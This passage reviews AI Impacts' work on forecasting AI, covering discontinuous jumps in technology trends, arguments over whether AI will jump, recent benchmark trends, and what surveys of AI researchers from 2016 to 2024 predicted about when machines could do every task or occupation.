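Some of these jumps happened when steady progress crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. But planes could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When one set the record in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Missiles made a similar jump, because an unpowered missile has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean. Grace noted that someone who had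 followed rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

Jumps were also more common in features of a product, such as its size, than in measures closer to its purpose. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, used mainly to frighten Parisians, fired shells 25 miles into the air. Such jumps may reflect what someone was willing to build more than what had just become possible.

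Many jumps coincided with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, superconducting temperatures had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, then began rising by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace called this link a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, progress after a jump is likely to be faster than before instead of returning to the old trend.

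A famous invention can also change the rate of progress without a clear jump. Book output in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and soon after the printing press was invented it was doubling every 43. The jump AI Impacts measured at that time was not much larger than others in nearby centuries.

### A sample chosen for jumps

About a third of the trends (32%) had at least one large robust jump. AI Impacts treated this as a loose upper bound for technology in general, because it had looked for trends that seemed abrupt. Four of the ten events also concern speed across the Atlantic, which reflects the choice of measures as much as it reflects technology. The choice of measures could also affect the patterns, since people may be better at noticing jumps in the size of ships than in less visible measures.

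The average trend had a 0.1% chance of a large robust jump each year, or about 3% over 30 years. But this average includes long periods when little happened, and AI is moving quickly. Large robust jumps made up 14% of the progress in an average trend, which may be a better guide for a fast-moving field. Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

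### Would AI itself jump?

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) reviews eleven arguments that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies. The staff found none of them convincing but considered the question open.

| Argument for a jump | AI Impacts' main reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Humans achieve far more than apes after a short period of evolution | Evolution was not selecting for what humans are good at | Weak, but research could change this |
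| Slightly larger brains seem to bring large gains, so more hardware might too | Developers would already be using a lot of hardware | Weak, but research could change this |
| AI will help to improve AI, making each step faster | Feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate | The reply wins for now |
| Intelligence may depend on one simple discovery | People have made many simple discoveries, and jumps are still rare | Weak |
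| Developers can quickly make many copies of an AI | The copies would replace a slightly worse program | Confused |
| Hardware sufficient to find and train an AI could run vast numbers of them | Those AIs would also replace slightly worse ones | Weak, but perhaps misunderstood |
| A new technology may start at a high level | An important gain would also appear as a jump in some older, broader measure | Unlikely |
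| DeepMind's AlphaZero may have been a jump in playing several games | One case says little about the rest of AI | Not investigated |
| An AI that matches people at everything will far exceed them at some things | People can often use machines for those things already | Countered, barring new evidence |
| Steady progress may cross a threshold where AI becomes much more valuable | Developers will spend more to reach it, which offsets much of the gain | Weak |
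| Overtaking humans may be such a threshold | People's abilities vary, and so do tasks | Weak |

AI Impacts started from an "extremely low base rate" of jumps, when it had verified only about five that each amounted to more than ten years of progress. By April 2020 it had found 20 robust ones, so its starting point was probably too sceptical. The following month it revised the page containing the earlier count but left the count unchanged.

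The reply about valuable thresholds is only partly convincing. AI Impacts imagined a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so buyers would get a much better gun at a much higher price. Nuclear weapons fit this account fairly well. But the argument only holds if manufacturers know where the threshold is, and AI developers may not know which improvement will let a system replace a worker.

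The feedback argument does not necessarily imply a jump, as AI Impacts acknowledged, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. There is now some evidence of feedback. Globaia reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. METR also warned that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. A single doubling would make the trend steeper, but an intelligence explosion would require the pace to keep increasing.

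### AI since 2023

AI Impacts' investigation included two AI trends, image recognition and chess, and neither had a jump of more than ten years' progress. Grace's 2013 report also showed mostly regular progress. The evidence on image recognition is thin, however, because there were only two earlier years of contest results to compare AlexNet with.

Epoch AI combines nearly 40 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. It found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it advised caution about estimates for models from before 2023. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI later put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

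This is mainly a change of slope, so the error in a forecast based on the old trend keeps growing. After a jump, progress could continue at its old speed, and the error would stay at a fixed number of years. Someone who extended the 8-point trend from June 2024 would have expected a score of 150 in December 2026, about 16 months after GPT-5 reached it.

There may also have been a small jump. Applying AI Impacts' formula to Epoch AI's scores, with 8 points a year as the earlier rate, gives a jump of about seven months for OpenAI's o1-mini, which raised the record from 130 to 136.6 in 12 weeks. OpenAI's o1 raised it to 142.7 three months later, adding another six months. By June 2026 the record was 162.5, about 25 months ahead of the old trend. Half of that lead appeared in the second half of 2024, and the rest built up over the next year and a half. The size of the first jump is uncertain,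 since the 90% interval for o1-mini's score runs from 133 to 138.

Neither step comes close to AI Impacts' ten-year minimum, but that standard suits slower technologies better. At 8 points a year, a ten-year jump would need at least 80 points, four times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A jump of one or two years would upset many AI forecasts.

Individual benchmarks can rise abruptly even when overall ability does not. Suppose a benchmark follows the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used, with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.3 (both chosen for illustration). A model with an index score of 135 gets 1% of the questions right, one at 140 gets 5%, and one at 160 gets 95%. At 14 index points a year, the best models would go from 1% to 5% in about four months. They would reach 95% 17 months after that, whereas a straight line through the first two results would predict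 another nine years.

METR's Time Horizon benchmark avoids this problem by measuring the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, which has no maximum. Epoch AI found that progress on it sped up by 40% in October 2024, which also looks like a change of slope. The agreement between the two measures is useful but not conclusive, because reasoning models may be unusually good at the kinds of task that both include.

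## What did the project learn from other people's predictions?

AI Impacts also studied the guesses it hoped to replace. How much weight a guess deserves depends partly on who makes it and how the question is asked. The project published an edited collection of public predictions in 2015 and began surveying AI researchers in 2016.

### Sixty-five public predictions

The collection came from MIRI, which had commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to gather statements about when human-level AI would arrive. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* explains how the staff cut it from 95 predictions to 65. They removed duplicates, statements not about general AI, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and survey results entered as one person's view. They also added a few predictions that MIRI's collectors had missed.

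Few people state a probability when they talk about the future, so the staff translated each statement into one or both of two dates. The first is the latest year in which the speaker implied that AI was less likely than not to exist. The second is the earliest year in which they implied that it was more likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both, while "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the first. The median was 2033 for the first date and 2037 for the second. This coding makes some people look more cautious than they are. For example, if someone says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000, the dataset records 3000 as their second date.

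The staff used the dataset to look for biases. One suspicion, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict AI will arrive just in time for them to see it. If so, older people should predict shorter waits, but age and predicted wait had almost no correlation (−0.017). Another possible bias is that AI may always seem about equally far away. Predictions from before and after 2000 gave similar waits, although most of them were made within twenty years of one another. The six oldest predictions, from before 1980, all gave waits shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64.

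People who volunteered a prediction in public tended to give earlier dates than similar people who answered a survey. AI Impacts put the difference at around a decade, though it found this difference in only about half of the surveys it checked. People with a surprising view have more reason to publicize it, so public statements probably skew toward early dates.

### Why did AGI researchers expect AI sooner?

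The largest differences were between professions. The table covers predictions made since 2000 and gives the median year by which each group thought AI was more likely than not to have arrived.

| Group | Predictions | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) considered three explanations for why AGI researchers' predictions were 18 years earlier than those of other AI researchers. AGI researchers might be too optimistic about their own projects, as most people are. They might know more because they are closer to the work. Or people who already expected AGI soon might be more likely to choose to work on it. If the most optimistic third of AI researchers moved into AGI, AGI researchers would predict earlier dates even if they knew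 nothing extra. Grace found it hard to imagine that this selection had no effect.

It matters which explanation is right, because expertise is a reason to listen to AGI researchers, while selection and excessive optimism are reasons to discount what they say. Grace hoped that the spread of dates within each group might show which was right. Excessive optimism should shorten every AI researcher's predicted wait by some fraction. Selection should make the AGI group resemble the early part of the AI group, and expertise might produce a narrower band of dates. But all three would produce similar graphs and roughly fitted the data. She concluded that she could not infer much this way, so the project still could not distinguish selection from expertise.

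AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* concludes that experts' dates are probably too early, by "roughly decades". The staff treated the gaps between different groups' predictions as a rough upper limit on the bias, which makes it at most about two decades for AGI researchers compared with other AI researchers. They admitted that it was hard to rule out expertise as a cause of these gaps. Because the same gaps could exist without any bias, the conclusion depends mostly on their argument that optimists are more likely to enter the field.

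### The survey of 2016

A survey can reach researchers who would never announce a date in public. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views about it would not be more likely to reply.

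The main question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three points, such as the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this happening. The researchers fitted a curve through each person's points and averaged the curves. The average curve reached a 10% chance after 9 years and a 50% chance after 45 years, in 2061.

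Respondents disagreed widely. The average forecast reached a 50% chance after 30 years among those with a first degree from Asia, and after 74 years among those with one from North America. Seniority and number of citations did not predict a person's answer. This is reassuring, because the researchers who ignored the invitation had longer careers and more citations than those who replied. Respondents did not seem to realize how much they differed. More than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

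### Two ways to move the answer by decades

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that two ways of asking for the same forecast produced inconsistent answers. Half of the respondents chose a year for a given probability, and the other half chose a probability for a given year. The first group put a 50% chance of AI 40 years away, while the second group put the chance of AI within 40 years at 30%. Asking for a probability led to later dates for nearly everything in the survey, including most individual jobs. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which version is more accurate, so they averaged the two.

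The other framing had a larger effect. Some respondents considered occupations instead of tasks and estimated when machines could do every job better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the median answers before any curve-fitting.

| What machines can do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson's job | 13.5 | 60% |
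| Surgeon's job | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 1% |
| Every occupation | 90 | 0.01% |
| Every task | 40 | 10% |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date respondents gave for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, but it was 50 years later. The gap was wider on the averaged curves, at 122 years for occupations and 45 for tasks. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every task ten years before they could do an AI researcher's job.

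The order of the questions may explain some of this. People in the occupations group first considered the four jobs in the table, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and then estimated when all occupations would be. Thinking about a particular job may bring to mind difficulties that "every task" does not. Yet this group's answers were also inconsistent, with a median of 100 years for the occupation they named and 90 for all occupations, including that one.

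The dates 2061 and 2138 both reflect what machine learning researchers believed in 2016, so a forecaster can't resolve the difference by choosing the question that looks more careful.

### How much would less hardware have mattered?

The survey also covered the inputs that the rest of the project had tried to measure. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made if one of these inputs had grown more slowly over the previous decade.

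| Imagined change | Median loss of progress | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 71 |
| Hardware costs fall 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 64 |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% | 71 |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |

These answers imply that hardware and algorithms are equally important. That matches the top of Grace's 2013 range, but most later comparisons with chip prices attribute more of the progress to algorithms. The answers also imply that doubling the number of researchers produces much less than twice the progress. The losses add up to 210%, so they are not shares of a total. For instance, funding pays for researchers and hardware, so its effect overlaps with theirs.

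The wording may have influenced the answers about hardware. The hardware question gave 75% and 20% as examples of possible replies, while the questions about data, funding and algorithms gave only 20%. It also included the claim that hardware costs had fallen 20-fold in ten years. That is a tenfold fall every 7.7 years, about half the rate AI Impacts had published the year before. Still, few other sources show how researchers themselves divide the credit, and these respondents evidently did not give nearly all of it to either hardware or ideas.

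### How far in twenty years?

Hanson distrusted direct questions about dates. Starting in 2012, he asked AI experts he met how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. Experts know their subfield's past better than AI's future, and others can extrapolate from their answers. A subfield that covered 10% of the distance in twenty years would need another 180 years at the same pace, and one that covered 5% would need another 380.

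Most answers in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) put progress toward human-level ability at 10% or less, which implies that reaching it would take well over a century. Claire Cardie gave a higher figure, 20%, for natural language processing, and two experts thought that constraint satisfaction, which includes problems like SAT, had already passed the human level. Peter Norvig's answer was too mixed to fit the format. He thought that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable, but that deeper question answering still had far to go.

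The method assumes a constant pace of progress. Few of Hanson's experts had noticed any acceleration, although the table lists four who had, while AI Impacts' summary mentions one. In the 2016 survey, by contrast, 67% of respondents thought that machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their career than in the first, and only 10% thought the opposite. Their median career was six years long, so they were describing the early years of deep learning. Hanson received his first answers before most of that period.

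The extrapolation can fail badly, as it did for language. Cardie's answer in 2013 implied human-level ability in about 2093. In 2016 Henry Kautz estimated that the field had come 10% of the way in the previous twenty years, which implies about 2196, though he thought progress was speeding up. Language models have since progressed far faster than either rate.

### Milestones that have come due

Forecasts of human-level AI are hard to score before it arrives, but the 2016 survey also included 32 narrower milestones. Respondents gave 20 of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach the milestone in less than a year if it chose to. The table compares seven of the forecasts with well-known results.

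| Milestone | Even chance by | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in July 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, using video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in October 2019, without using video |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | SpeedFolding, a fast robot for its time, took nearly two minutes per garment in 2022 |
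| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | Possibly met in 2023, and certainly by 2024 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games in March 2020 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade on a US history exam that includes essays in March 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems in November 2025 |

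Five of the seven came before or close to the forecast date. The Putnam result was about 25 years early, even allowing for the problems having been public for almost a year. The folding robot was clearly late. StarCraft is harder to score because the survey required only that a laboratory could beat the very best players from video within a year if it tried, and that might have been possible. Angry Birds, a game of knocking down towers with a catapult, looked like another miss. Respondents gave AI an even chance of beating the best players by 2019, but people were still substantially better in mid-2018, according to *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018).

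Seven hand-picked milestones cannot show whether the respondents' probabilities were accurate overall. But the errors run in both directions, so moving all the dates in one direction would not have corrected them. Respondents expected robots to fold laundry 28 years before AI could match the best Putnam entrants, but AI progressed much faster in mathematics than they expected, and robots progressed more slowly in folding laundry.

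The 2016 respondents expected AI to reach the Python milestone in 2024, which was about right. The 2022 respondents had seen six more years of progress but gave a less accurate forecast. As 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, they didn't expect AI to reach the milestone until around 2027, although in 2022 it was only a year or two away from doing so.

### From 2061 to 2042

AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. In the table, the dates are the years by which the average forecast reaches 50%.

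| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The predicted date for AI that can do every task hardly moved from 2016 to 2022. A separate survey in late 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022), also found a 50% chance by 2060, using a slightly easier definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date then moved about 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Most of the narrow milestones moved closer too. AI Impacts notes that the expected wait for AI to write a bestselling novel fell by more than half, putting the date at about 2030. Respondents in 2016 had expected it in 2049.

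The 2023 round drew on six publication venues instead of two, so a change in who answered could explain part of the fall. It probably does not explain all of it, because the date fell another five years in the next round, which also used six venues. AI Impacts ran that round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. About 10% of the people contacted replied. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

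The gap between the predictions for tasks and occupations has narrowed since 2022 but is still 56 years, and the researchers who run the survey do not know why it is so large.

The field as a whole has moved towards 2033, the date AGI researchers were giving before 2015. We would expect this if Grace's expertise explanation is correct, since she suggested that what AGI researchers knew might take time to reach everyone else. But it is too early to say the AGI researchers were right, because 2033 has not come and the wider field still expects a later date.

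### Why ask at all?

In her 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Grace said she would not use her own survey's answers about the date of high-level AI as her main guess. She called asking machine learning researchers for that date "probably pretty uninformative" and their answers "a small amount of evidence". She thought the researchers' knowledge might be more useful in combination with other evidence, and the rest of AI Impacts' work was meant to help with that.

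Grace and colleagues were a little more hopeful in their 2017 paper. They acknowledged that political experts in a long-term study had predicted worse than crude extrapolation did, and that scientific breakthroughs might be even harder to predict. But progress in many technologies has been regular over long periods, and experts could use that regularity. The average of many people's forecasts also tends to be more accurate than the forecast of one person picked at random. Researchers would eventually be able to use the milestones to tell which individuals had forecast well.

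Averaging reduces only errors that differ from person to person. If a question leads nearly everyone to predict too late a date, a larger sample makes the wrong answer more precise. The 2023 round had almost eight times as many respondents as the first, but its two dates were still 69 years apart.

The case for repeating the same questions is stronger, because a fixed bias in the wording matters less when comparing one round with the next. Grace also told Wiblin and Harris that if AI were very close, she would expect many more researchers to give close dates. On that view, the survey could warn that AI was close, though so far it has been slow to register progress. Researchers' predicted dates moved much earlier only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when anyone with an internet connection could see that language models had improved.
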